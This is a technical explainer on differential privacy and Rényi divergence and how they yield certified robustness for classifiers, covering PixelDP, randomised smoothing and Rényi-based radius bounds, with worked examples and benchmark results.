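# Certifying AI behaviour with differential privacy and Rényi divergence

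## Differential privacy as a limit on how much an output can change

A randomised computer program has differential privacy (DP) if a small change to its input changes the probabilities of its possible outputs by no more than a fixed amount. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined DP in 2006 so that a statistics office or a company could publish figures about a population without revealing much about any one person in it. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since used it, according to NIST, the US standards agency. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's advice for organisations that have to assess software vendors' claims about DP.

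Since 2018, researchers have also used this mathematics to prove that small amounts of tampering with an AI model's input cannot overturn a right answer. It applies because a model also turns an input into an output. Such proofs matter because even a small sticker on a stop sign can make a self-driving car's classifier label it a yield sign. If small changes to the input can shift the model's output probabilities only slightly, and the right answer starts with a large enough lead, no tampering of that size can overturn it. A proof of this is called a certificate. Certificates for images, text, explanations and generated answers differ considerably, but they all use the same definition and a few rules.

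### The definition

A randomised mechanism is a program that draws random numbers as it runs, so that one input leads to a whole distribution of outputs. Neighbouring inputs are two inputs that differ by no more than an allowed change. In the original setting they are two databases that differ in one person's record. A mechanism M is (ε,δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

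P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality also holds with x and x′ swapped, so it limits how far a probability can fall as well as how far it can rise. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure ε-DP.

Randomised response, an old survey technique, is about the simplest example. A respondent asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The interviewer can still estimate the share of true yeses in the sample, because they know the probability of a false answer.

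People can easily misjudge how much change a given ε permits, because ε is an exponent in the bound. The values below assume δ = 0.

| ε | e^ε | Event with probability 10%: range on a neighbouring input | Event with probability one in a million: highest value on a neighbouring input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 9.0% to 11.1% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 2.72 | 3.7% to 27.2% | 2.7 in a million |
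| 10 | 22,026 | 0.0005% to 99.996% | 2.2% |

At ε = 10, the guarantee barely limits the probability of ordinary events. It still constrains very rare events, though a probability of one in a million can rise to about one in 45.

The δ term is there mostly because of Gaussian noise. A mechanism can achieve pure ε-DP by adding noise to a number from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, with a width proportional to the number's sensitivity (the most it can differ between neighbouring inputs). Gaussian noise does not give pure ε-DP for any ε, because the ratio between two slightly shifted bell curves grows without limit in the tails. Mironov (2017) points out in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that a Gaussian mechanism instead satisfies a whole curve of (ε,δ) pairs, and that quoting only one pair discards the rest. The same δ can also describe either a guarantee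 that weakens gradually in unlucky runs or a program that reveals the secret outright with probability δ. The guarantee is also weak for events that are rare compared with δ. With δ = 10⁻⁵, a one-in-a-million event may become more than ten times as likely, however small ε is.

### Post-processing, group privacy and composition

Under the post-processing rule, any further computation on the output of a DP mechanism keeps the guarantee, provided it does not use the input again. Such a computation depends on the input only through the output, so it cannot make x and x′ easier to tell apart. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice (2026)* lists this among the basic properties of DP, and it is probably the most useful of them for certificates. If noise is added at the first layer of a neural network, the remaining layers are post-processing and need no analysis.

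Group privacy extends the guarantee to inputs that are several allowed changes apart. An input k changes away from x can be reached in k single steps, and the guarantee applies at each step. Combining the steps gives a multiplier of e^(kε) and an additive term of δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)), since each step multiplies the δ left over from earlier ones. The guarantee weakens quickly as k grows. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, five steps give a multiplier of 148 and an additive term just under 0.001. At thirteen steps the additive term passes 1, and the guarantee no longer limits anything. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, includes distance in the definition itself, with a multiplier that grows with the distance between the inputs and a δ that stays fixed. When δ is above zero, this is a stronger requirement than the guarantee obtained by combining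 single steps.

Under basic composition, the ε's of mechanisms that run on the same input add up, and so do the δ's, even if someone chooses the second mechanism after seeing the output of the first. In randomised response, for example, two independent answers of "yes" have probability 9/16 from one kind of respondent and 1/16 from the other, so the ratio rises from 3 for one answer to 9 for two, and ε doubles. *Composition of Differential Privacy (2022)* likens the total to a budget that a designer divides among the parts of a system. A part with a larger share is more accurate but leaves less for the others.

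Simple addition overstates the loss, because some outputs are evidence for x and others for x′, and over many steps they partly cancel. Advanced composition theorems account for this but add a little to δ. For 100 steps at ε = 0.1 each, addition gives a total ε of 10, while the standard advanced theorem gives about 5.9 with an extra δ of 10⁻⁵. Even so, *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models (2025)* reports that deployments that started with ε at or below 1 have ended with values in two or even three digits, which the table above shows leave little of the guarantee.

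*Differential privacy from axioms (2025)* proves that any reasonable measure of privacy under which privacy loss grows more slowly than the number of steps is equivalent to (ε,δ)-DP, up to polynomial factors in the amount of data required. This is a strong argument for keeping the standard definition for privacy. For certificates, however, the choice of measure still matters a great deal, because a factor of two in a bound can decide whether a given image is covered at all.

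### Rényi divergence

The measure that does much of the work is a family named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. For two probability distributions P and Q and an order α greater than 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α−1)) · log E_{x∼Q}[(P(x)/Q(x))^α].

To compute the Rényi divergence of order α, we take the ratio of each output's probability under P to its probability under Q, raise it to the power α, average over outputs drawn from Q, take the logarithm, and divide by α−1. The divergence is zero when the distributions are the same. It never falls as α rises, because higher orders give more weight to the outputs with the largest ratios. At order infinity only the largest ratio counts, and D_∞(P‖Q) is its logarithm. As α falls towards 1, the divergence approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-ratio under P.

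In randomised response with truthful answers three times in four, the divergence between the answers of the two kinds of respondent is 0.55 at order 1, 0.85 at order 2, 1.07 at order 10 and 1.10 at order infinity. The last figure equals the ε given earlier, because a mechanism is ε-DP exactly when the order-infinity divergence between its outputs on any two neighbouring inputs is at most ε. *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling (2026)* uses this equivalence as the starting point for a wider set of such translations.

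Mironov used the finite orders to define a separate privacy guarantee. A mechanism M satisfies (α,ε)-Rényi DP if D_α(M(x)‖M(x′)) ≤ ε for all neighbouring x and x′. Post-processing preserves this guarantee because of the data processing inequality, which *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence (2012)* presents. It states that running both distributions through the same computation cannot increase the divergence between them. Under composition, the ε values add at each fixed order. Group privacy is less convenient, since doubling the distance between inputs halves the order and triples ε, but Gaussian noise doesn't require this rule. The divergence between two Gaussians of standard deviation σ whose centres lie μ apart is exactly αμ²/(2σ²), so one can substitute the larger distance for μ.

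An (α,ε)-Rényi DP guarantee implies an (ε + log(1/δ)/(α−1), δ)-DP guarantee for any δ between 0 and 1. Privacy accounting software converts each step's guarantee to a form such as Rényi DP, adds them up, and converts the total back to (ε,δ)-DP.

Certificates can often skip the conversion and use a bound on events directly. Let E be any event and D the divergence of order α of P from Q. Then

P(E) ≤ (e^D · Q(E))^((α−1)/α).

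The proof applies Hölder's inequality once to bound the sum of P over E by a product of two factors, one containing the divergence and the other containing Q(E).

Suppose a classifier receives an image with Gaussian noise added and returns the wrong label with probability 1%. An attacker shifts the image by half a standard deviation of the noise. The Rényi divergence of order α between the two noisy images is α/8, and by post-processing the divergence between the two distributions of labels is no larger. At α = 6, the resulting upper bound on the probability of the wrong label is 4.0%, compared with a true worst case of 3.4%. The bound is 11% at α = 2 and exceeds 1 at α = 50. A low α keeps the divergence small but weakens the exponent in the bound, and a high α does the reverse, so whoever computes the certificate searches for the best α.

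Mironov gives figures for a mechanism with (10, 0.1)-Rényi DP. If an event has probability 0.5 on one input, its probability on a neighbouring input must be between 0.419 and 0.586. For a probability of 0.001, the range is 0.00042 to 0.00218, and for one in a million, the upper limit is 4.36 in a million. The relative range widens as events get rarer, which pure DP would not allow. Converting the guarantee to (ε,δ)-DP with δ = 10⁻⁵ gives a looser upper limit of about 14 in a million for the rarest of these events.

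The Rényi bound on event probabilities is loose even when P and Q are identical, a flaw Mironov lists as an open problem. In that case D is zero and P(E) equals Q(E), yet the bound at order 10 still allows an event with probability 0.5 under one distribution to have probability 0.536 under the other. Two fuller descriptions of a pair of distributions avoid this slack. The trade-off function gives the lowest miss rate any test can reach at each false alarm rate, and the privacy profile gives the smallest δ at every ε.

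### From a database to a single input

Researchers had connected privacy with robustness well before anyone applied DP to images. In *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, Dwork and Lei (2009) started from estimators designed to withstand outliers, such as the median. One extreme value barely changes the median but can change the mean by any amount. They argued that such estimators are a good starting point for DP because they already depend little on any one record. But robust estimators are only guaranteed to have this property on typical data, while DP has to hold for even the worst possible database. Dwork and Lei therefore introduced propose-test-release, an algorithm that proposes a limit on how far one record could move the answer, tests with a DP computation whether the limit suits the data, and then either releases the answer with noise scaled to that limit or refuses to answer.

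Whereas Dwork and Lei used robustness to obtain privacy, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) uses differential privacy to obtain robustness. Its system, PixelDP, treats a single image as the database and its pixels as the records. Neighbouring inputs are then two versions of one image that differ in a few pixels, or by a bounded total shift across all of them. For a text classifier, the records would be words. The definition of differential privacy doesn't have to change, because it only requires some notion of which inputs count as close.

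Certification relies on the stability that differential privacy (DP) guarantees, which holds whatever the adversary knows and however much computing power it has. The attacker may therefore know the image, the model and the amount of noise, and no person's data is at stake. The parameters also change meaning. In a privacy setting, somebody must judge whether ε = 1 is an acceptable risk to the people in the data, whereas a certificate uses ε only as an intermediate quantity, to check whether the leading answer is far enough ahead to stay in the lead after any change that ε allows.

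Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019), in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, show that a classifier is robust in their sense, on essentially every input, exactly when it satisfies Rényi DP for the same distance between inputs. The equivalence follows easily because they define robustness as closeness of output distributions. A user wants to know that the label stays the same, and proving that from close distributions takes a further argument about the top answer's lead on the particular input.

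This use of DP differs from DP training, which is far better known in machine learning. In DP training, the input is the whole training set, neighbouring inputs are training sets that differ in one example, and the output is the trained model. Noise added during training protects the people whose data the developer used. It gives no guarantee about how the model responds to a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it, because the photograph isn't part of the input that the definition covers. Conversely, a classifier that adds noise to its input pixels may still have memorised its training data. Lecuyer and colleagues describe the two uses as completely different and orthogonal.

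### Certificates and randomised smoothing

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a given input can alter a stated property of the output, usually the predicted label. A test in which attacks fail does not prove this because, as Zhao stresses, an attack is a search, and a search may find nothing simply because it was a poor one. Researchers learned this when a series of defences withstood the attacks their designers tried but soon failed against stronger ones.

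The certified radius is the largest change to the input that the certificate covers, under a chosen measure of distance. For images, the common measure is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 covers turning one pixel from black to white, or changing a thousand pixels by about 3% of the scale each, which most people would not notice.

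Randomised smoothing is the usual way to obtain such certificates for large models. It runs an ordinary model, called the base model, on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common or highest-scoring answer. Because of the added noise, the distribution of the base model's answers moves little when the input changes slightly, which keeps the returned answer stable. The method works with any base model architecture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) introduced the name in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They wanted a name without "DP" because their sharper analysis no longer used differential privacy.

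Running a model on thousands of noisy copies of an input does not weaken the guarantee, even though privacy loss adds up over repeated runs under composition. The certificate concerns the most probable answer under the full distribution, which is fixed for a given input, and the copies serve only to estimate it. Sampling does add a small chance that the estimate is wrong. Cohen and colleagues set this chance so that a certificate would be wrong at most one time in a thousand.

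A certificate proves that the answer is constant, but a constant answer can be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has an unlimited certified radius everywhere. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. One classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was right on 67% of unaltered images and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. It classified the other 18% or so correctly but without a certificate that large. Some of those images may be open to attack, but others may be safe, because the method can fail to certify an input even when no allowed change would alter the answer.

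Measuring certified accuracy requires the true labels, which are available for a test set but not for the inputs a system receives in use. For those inputs, the operator has the answer and its radius, and can choose to act only on answers with a large radius. Whether an answer is correct depends on the base model.

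## Certifying a single prediction by adding noise

Lecuyer and colleagues built PixelDP by adding a layer of random noise to an ordinary image classifier and averaging the classifier's scores over many draws of that noise. A short calculation on the average scores then shows whether any change to the image, up to a chosen size, could change the top label. The calculation doesn't depend on how most of the classifier works, so it is no harder for a large network than for a small one. Other methods now give stronger guarantees from the same noise, but PixelDP's argument is short enough to follow in full. A later method, WordDP, applies it to text, with words in place of pixels.

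### How much noise

The layers before the noise form a function g, and the layers after it form a function h. For an image x, the network computes g(x), adds random noise Z, and passes the sum to h, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for each label, with the scores adding up to 1. The randomised output is A(x) = h(g(x) + Z).

The noise has to mask whatever an attack can do to g(x). That depends on the sensitivity of g, which for a network means the largest change in g's output per unit of change in the image. Laplace noise requires the change in output to be in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, while Gaussian noise uses the ℓ2 norm. For a sensitivity Δ and an attack of size L, the privacy literature supplies these formulas:

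| Noise | Standard deviation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | √2 · Δ · L / ε | (ε, 0)-DP |
| Gaussian | √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ · L / ε | (ε, δ)-DP, for ε ≤ 1 |

In their main experiments, Lecuyer and colleagues set ε to 1 and δ to 0.05. With L = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the Gaussian formula gives a standard deviation of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. Noise of that strength, added to every colour value of a 299-by-299-pixel image, has an ℓ2 norm of about 130, more than a thousand times the size of the attack. The classifier has to recognise objects through this noise, which is why the method reduces accuracy.

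If the noise stays fixed, doubling the attack size doubles ε and leaves δ unchanged, as long as ε stays at or below 1 in the Gaussian case. (The general group privacy rule would also raise δ.) A network designed for attacks of size 0.1 can therefore still certify some images against larger attacks. For each image, the certified radius is the largest attack size L that passes the test below, and PixelDP searches for this value.

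By post-processing, the final scores satisfy the same (ε,δ) guarantee as the noisy layer.

### From stable scores to a stable label

DP limits the probabilities of events, but PixelDP picks its label by comparing average scores. The link between the two is a bound on averages. Let A(x) now stand for the score of one particular label, and let x′ be any image within distance L of x. Then

E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(x′)] + δ.

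The proof uses the fact that the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the quantity exceeds t. For each t, "the score exceeds t" is an event, so DP gives P(A(x) > t) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x′) > t) + δ. Integrating both sides over t turns the two probabilities into the two averages. The δ is unchanged because the interval has length 1. If scores ran from 0 to b instead, the last term would be bδ.

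The bound holds only if the scores are not negative. An early version of the paper incorrectly stated the same bound for outputs that can be negative. It fails for them because multiplying a negative average by e^ε makes the right-hand side smaller. The corrected version bounds the positive and negative parts separately, which extends the method to models that predict a number. The error did not affect the results for classifiers.

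Now let p be the average score of the top label on the original image and q the highest average among the other labels. Applying the bound in each direction limits what an attacker can do:

- the top label's average on x′ is at least (p − δ)/e^ε;
- every other label's average on x′ is at most e^ε · q + δ.

The label cannot change if the first quantity is larger than the second. Multiplying both by e^ε and rearranging gives PixelDP's decision rule:

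p > e^(2ε) · q + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

The exponent is 2ε because the attacker may lower the top score by a factor of e^ε and raise a rival's by the same factor. Each change also adds a δ term. When we multiply through by e^ε to clear the denominator, the δ from the rival's rise becomes e^ε δ and the δ from the top score's fall stays as it is, so the coefficient of δ is 1 + e^ε.

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the rule is p > 7.39q + 0.19. If the runner-up has an average score of 1%, the top label needs 26%. In the worst case, where the runner-up has all the remaining score, the top label needs just over 90%.

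### Why δ is not a failure probability

A certificate with δ = 0.05 would hold with certainty if the average scores were known exactly, even though people who work on privacy often describe δ as the chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose that with probability δ the noise gives no protection and the attacker can choose any score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so this moves the average by at most δ, and the decision rule already allows for that much.

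In practice, h is too complicated to average exactly, so PixelDP estimates the averages by running the network repeatedly with fresh noise, typically a few hundred times for a certificate. It then applies the decision rule with a lower confidence limit in place of p and an upper one in place of q. This sampling is the only source of uncertainty in the certificate, and more runs can make that uncertainty as small as desired. According to Lecuyer and colleagues, an attacker can raise the chance of a false certificate only by submitting the same image many times or by controlling the random number generator.

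The guarantee applies to the ideal classifier, which uses exact averages, and a sampled prediction may also fail to match it by giving no answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay inside the certified radius and still make the top two labels almost tie. The true top label doesn't change, but a procedure that declines to answer when the vote is close will then decline often. Anyone who relies on such a classifier to keep answering, and not just to avoid wrong answers, would need a certificate with some margin.

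The rule accepts any scores between 0 and 1, so each run can also count as a single vote for its top-scoring label. In the PixelDP experiments, votes gave higher certified accuracy than the network's graded scores, because they push the averages further apart and allow tighter confidence limits. But actual attacks succeeded slightly more often against the voting version, so a better certificate does not always mean a more robust model.

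### Where to put the noise

The simplest place for the noise is the image itself. No layers come before it, so the sensitivity is exactly 1.

Designers can also add the noise after the first layer. In most image classifiers this layer is a convolution, which is linear, so its sensitivity is a norm of its weight matrix. For ℓ2 attacks and Gaussian noise, this norm is the largest singular value. For ℓ1 attacks and Laplace noise, it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any column. Training can lower the network's error by enlarging the weights before the noise until the noise is small relative to the signal. The true sensitivity then exceeds the value used to set the noise. Lecuyer and colleagues prevented this by rescaling or projecting the weights during training to hold the sensitivity fixed. They also removed a standard preprocessing step that adjusts each image by its own average and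 spread, because it makes the sensitivity depend on the image.

If the noise is added deeper in the network, one can bound the sensitivity by multiplying the sensitivities of the preceding layers, but this bound becomes looser with every layer. Some common layers, such as batch normalisation, have no convenient bound. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the noise early and treating the remaining layers as post-processing.

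The post-processing argument fails if any later layer receives the input without the noise. Many networks contain skip connections, which carry one layer's output past several others to a later layer. If a skip connection starts before the noise and ends after it, h receives a clean copy of the image's features alongside the noisy one. h could then depend only on the clean copy, and the scores would be a deterministic function of the image with no guarantee. Skip connections that start after the noise do no harm. The PixelDP classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, was a residual network, which has skip connections throughout, and its noise came after the first convolution.

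The fourth option is to put the noise in a separate network in front of the classifier. Lecuyer and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input and is often used to clean up noisy images. They trained a small one with noise after its first convolution and placed it before Inception-v3, a large image classifier from Google already trained on ImageNet. They then trained the combined network for another 20,000 steps with the autoencoder's weights frozen. Inception runs entirely after the noise, so the proof covers it without any change to its structure. The combined network was the first certified classifier for ImageNet, at a time when rival certified defences could handle only small networks.

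*Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2020) adds noise to both the input and the first hidden layer, so that one model can both protect its training data and certify its predictions. If the input noise alone covers attacks of size κ and the hidden-layer noise alone covers attacks of size φ, the paper's theorem covers attacks of size κφ/(κ+φ) for the combination. When κ = φ = 1, that is only 0.5, because composition adds the two ε's. For certification alone, the second source of noise would be worth adding only if it considerably widened the top score's lead over the others.

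The proof requires noise only when the model makes a prediction, but a classifier must also be trained on noisy inputs to reach useful certified accuracy. Lecuyer and colleagues report certified accuracy near zero without this training. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that, with the Laplace version of PixelDP on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 is 55.7% for a network trained on noisy images and 10.6% for one that was not, which is about the accuracy of guessing among ten classes.

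### A worked example

Suppose the top label has an average score of 0.99 and the runner-up 0.01, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on the pixels, so that Δ = 1. Cohen and colleagues rewrote PixelDP's test as a single formula for the radius. The decision rule fixes the largest δ that the scores can afford at a given ε:

δ = (p − e^(2ε) · q) / (1 + e^ε).

Putting this δ into the Gaussian noise formula and solving for the attack size gives

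L = σε / √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

At ε = 1, the numerator of δ is 0.99 − 7.389 × 0.01 = 0.916 and the denominator is 3.718, so δ is 0.246. The square root is 1.802, and the radius is σ/1.802, or 0.555σ. At ε = 0.5, the same steps give a radius of 0.318σ. For noise of σ = 0.25, the largest certified radius is therefore about 0.14.

A δ of 0.246 gives the largest radius here, but it would be far too large for privacy, because it would allow a program to publish the whole database about one time in four.

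The theorem behind the noise formula holds only for ε up to 1, where the radius is still rising. Without that cap, the formula would give a radius of about 0.80σ at an ε near 2. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) found that many published studies had used the formula at settings where it adds too little noise for the stated guarantee. In a certificate, that mistake could produce a false guarantee. Laplace noise has no cap on ε. With δ = 0 the rule becomes ε < ½ ln(p/q), which is 2.30 for these scores, and the certificate covers ℓ1 attacks up to 1.62σ.

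Even where it is valid, the Gaussian formula requires more noise than necessary. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2018) attributes the excess to the usual proof, which relies on a simple sufficient condition for DP. In the example, an exact calculation at ε = 1 gives a δ of about 0.013, while the formula gives 0.246.

The decision rule is also loose. At ε = 1, even with δ = 0, it allows for the top score falling from 0.99 to 0.36. But the other labels' scores initially total only 0.01, and the same DP guarantee keeps that total from rising above 0.027, so the top score cannot fall below 0.973. These two sources of slack account for the whole difference between 0.555σ and the 2.33σ that Cohen and colleagues prove for the same scores.

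### The 2018 results and what has overtaken them

Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on five image datasets. The table gives the ordinary accuracy, with no attack, of networks they built to withstand ℓ2 attacks of increasing size. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Attack size L | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
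| No defence | 99.2% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 77.5% |
| 0.03 | 99.1% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 73.4% | not tested |
| 0.1 | 99.1% | 93.1% | 87.0% | 62.4% | 68.3% |
| 0.3 | 98.2% | 79.6% | 70.9% | 44.3% | 57.7% |
| 1.0 | 11% | 28.2% | 44.3% | 22.1% | 37.7% |

At L = 0.1, the defence lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on ImageNet and 8.5 on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy was about 60% on both for attacks of size up to roughly 0.1. Noisier networks did worse against small attacks but better against large ones. On ImageNet, the network for L = 0.3 had a certified accuracy of 40% at a radius of 0.2.

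These attacks are very small. Changing a hundred colour values by 1% of the brightness scale each gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.1. A sticker that changes a thousand values by half the scale each has an ℓ2 norm of about 16, so the certificates are far too small to cover the stop-sign attack that motivated the work.

The networks withstood attacks much larger than those they were certified against. Under a strong attack of size 0.5, the undefended ImageNet classifier fell to 11% accuracy, while the PixelDP version for L = 0.1 stayed above 60%. This is encouraging, but it is evidence about only one attack. Certificates also helped show which predictions to trust. On CIFAR-10, more than 60% of predictions had a certified radius above 0.05, and 93.9% of those were correct.

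Lecuyer and colleagues also compared PixelDP with an earlier certified defence by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter on SVHN. PixelDP was 93.1% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 79.6% for the earlier defence. Under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, PixelDP's accuracy was above 55% and the earlier defence's was below 20%, though these figures measure accuracy under a particular attack, not certified accuracy. The comparison also favours PixelDP because Wong and Kolter had designed their defence for a different kind of attack and could only run it on a much smaller network. Being able to use a larger network was a real advantage of PixelDP, but the result is weak evidence of which certificate is stronger.

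Wong and Kolter's defence was for the infinity norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value, and PixelDP did badly on this norm. A small change to every pixel can have a large ℓ2 norm, because the norm grows with the square root of the number of pixels. On MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, an infinity-norm attack of size 0.1 can have an ℓ2 norm of 2.8. Wong and Kolter's defence certified 91.6% of digits against such attacks, whereas PixelDP reached the same certified accuracy only up to an ℓ2 radius of 0.19. Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledged the weakness and called for noise mechanisms designed for the infinity norm.

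Researchers have since far surpassed the ℓ2 figures. A year later, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius five times the one in PixelDP's headline result. More recent systems reuse the autoencoder's approach of removing the noise before the image reaches an existing classifier, but with far better denoisers. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing noise. If the denoiser misestimates the noise, the resulting image is subtly wrong, so they train the classifier on the worst such errors. Their ImageNet system has a certified accuracy of 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.0, with 79% accuracy on unaltered images. They tested only 100 images, so each figure could be off by eight or nine points, but the gain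 over 2018 is much larger.

Progress against ℓ1 attacks is similar. In the 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10, uniform noise with a newer analysis certifies 69.8% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 55.7% for PixelDP's Laplace bound. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports more than 84% for its own method, which replaces the network with a linear approximation around each image, so its figures are only as reliable as that approximation.

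In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, including Lecuyer, return to DP by treating a diffusion model's denoising as a long series of Gaussian mechanisms. Each step uses a little information from the original image, and the method stops using the image once the total privacy loss reaches a preset limit. This lets the denoiser adapt to the image without invalidating the proof. The gains so far are modest and appear mainly under heavy noise. The original classifier is right on 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet images, but none of the versions they tested exceeds 70% with noise of σ = 1.0. They write that randomised smoothing can still certify predictions only against small attacks, and that it lowers accuracy on legitimate inputs.

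## Tighter certificates from Rényi divergence and hypothesis testing

In the worked example with scores of 0.99 and 0.01, PixelDP certifies the label against attacks up to 0.555σ, but the noise protects it against attacks more than four times as large. Researchers closed this gap within about a year, first with Rényi divergence and then with a 1933 theorem about statistical tests that does not use DP. Later work used two fuller forms of DP, which give the same radius as the theorem and also cover systems that add noise in several steps.

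Below, p and q are the probabilities that the base model picks the top label and the runner-up on a noisy copy of the image, and r is the size of the attack divided by σ.

### What one (ε,δ) pair leaves out

The curve of (ε,δ) pairs that Gaussian noise satisfies has an exact formula. Against an attack of r standard deviations, the smallest valid δ at each ε is

δ(ε) = Φ(r/2 − ε/r) − e^ε · Φ(−r/2 − ε/r),

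where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Each pair on the curve limits the runner-up's probability on the attacked image to e^ε · q + δ. In the example the top two labels share all the votes, so the label is safe as long as this limit stays below one half. The largest attack that passes depends heavily on which ε one uses:

| ε | Largest certified attack for votes of 0.99 and 0.01 |
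|---|---|
| 0 | 1.32σ |
| 1 | 1.90σ |
| 2.71 | 2.33σ |
| 3.5 | 2.13σ |
| 4 | none |

A small ε requires a large δ, and a large ε multiplies the runner-up's 1% by too much. The best compromise here is ε = 2.71, where an attack of 2.33σ has a δ of 0.35 and the limit is 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50. The best ε depends on the votes, and for votes of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.82. Anyone who fixes one pair of ε and δ before seeing the votes therefore certifies a smaller radius than they could on most images.

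PixelDP lost much more than this, for the two reasons given earlier. If it had used the exact δ above instead of the textbook noise formula, its decision rule would have certified about 1.32σ. The rest of the shortfall comes from the rule itself.

### The Rényi bound

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, kept PixelDP's noise but measured its effect with Rényi divergence. If an attack changes the top label, the divergence between the votes on the original and attacked images must be at least some minimum. The noise limits the divergence that an attack of size L can produce to at most αL²/(2σ²) at order α. When this limit is below the minimum, no attack of that size can change the label.

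The smallest change, in terms of divergence, that removes the top label from first place is one that brings the top two labels to a tie and leaves the others in their original proportions. From this, Li and colleagues derive the minimum divergence

m(α) = −log(1 − p − q + 2 · [(p^(1−α) + q^(1−α))/2]^(1/(1−α))).

The certified radius is then the largest value, over all orders α above 1, of

L = σ · √(2 · m(α)/α).

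In the example, 1 − p − q is zero. At α = 1.4, 0.99^(−0.4) is 1.004 and 0.01^(−0.4) is 6.310, with a mean of 3.657. Raising that mean to the power −2.5 gives 0.0391, and the negative logarithm of twice 0.0391 is 2.548. The radius is therefore σ · √(2 × 2.548/1.4) = 1.91σ. To two decimal places, no other order gives a larger radius. The radius is only slightly smaller at nearby orders, at 1.80σ both for α = 2 and as α approaches 1, but it falls to 0.88σ at α = 10.

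The general Rényi bound on an event's probability would certify 1.86σ if applied to the event that the runner-up wins a vote. Li and colleagues certify slightly more because they also use how the top label's probability changes.

The bound is still loose because it assumes that the base model can turn all the divergence between two noisy images into a change of votes. The labels usually differ much less than the images, since a label discards most of the information in an image. At an attack size of 1.91σ, the limit of the Rényi certificate, the top label still keeps at least 66% of the votes.

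For Laplace noise and attacks measured in the ℓ1 norm, the same method gives a radius of −λ · log(1 − p + q), where λ is the scale of the noise. In the example, the radius is 3.91λ, or 2.77σ, where σ is the noise's standard deviation. PixelDP's rule gives 1.62σ. According to Li and colleagues, other researchers had proved that no better bound is possible when there are only two labels. The formula comes from letting α go to infinity, and a limit on the order-infinity divergence is the same as pure ε-DP. Pure ε-DP was therefore already enough to give the best possible certificate for Laplace noise, and PixelDP's radius is smaller because of its decision rule.

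### Other divergences

Rényi divergence is one of many ways to measure how far apart two distributions are. *Extensions and Limitations of Randomized Smoothing for Robustness Guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) extends Li and colleagues' work by studying how the choice of divergence affects the guarantee. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) gives a general method based on f-divergences. An f-divergence between distributions P and Q is the average of f(P(x)/Q(x)) over outputs x drawn from Q, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is an f-divergence. A Rényi divergence is not quite one, but it can be computed from one.

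The attacker can only move the centre of the noise. Dvijotham and colleagues replace the resulting set of noise distributions with a larger set that is easier to handle, containing every distribution whose divergence from the original noise is no greater than an attack could produce. A certificate for the larger set also covers the real attacks, though it may be needlessly cautious. If one knows only the votes, the whole problem comes down to three unknowns: the probabilities a, b and c of the top label, the runner-up and all other labels on the attacked image. A computer then minimises

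a − b, subject to a + b + c = 1 and D_f((a, b, c)‖(p, q, 1 − p − q)) ≤ τ,

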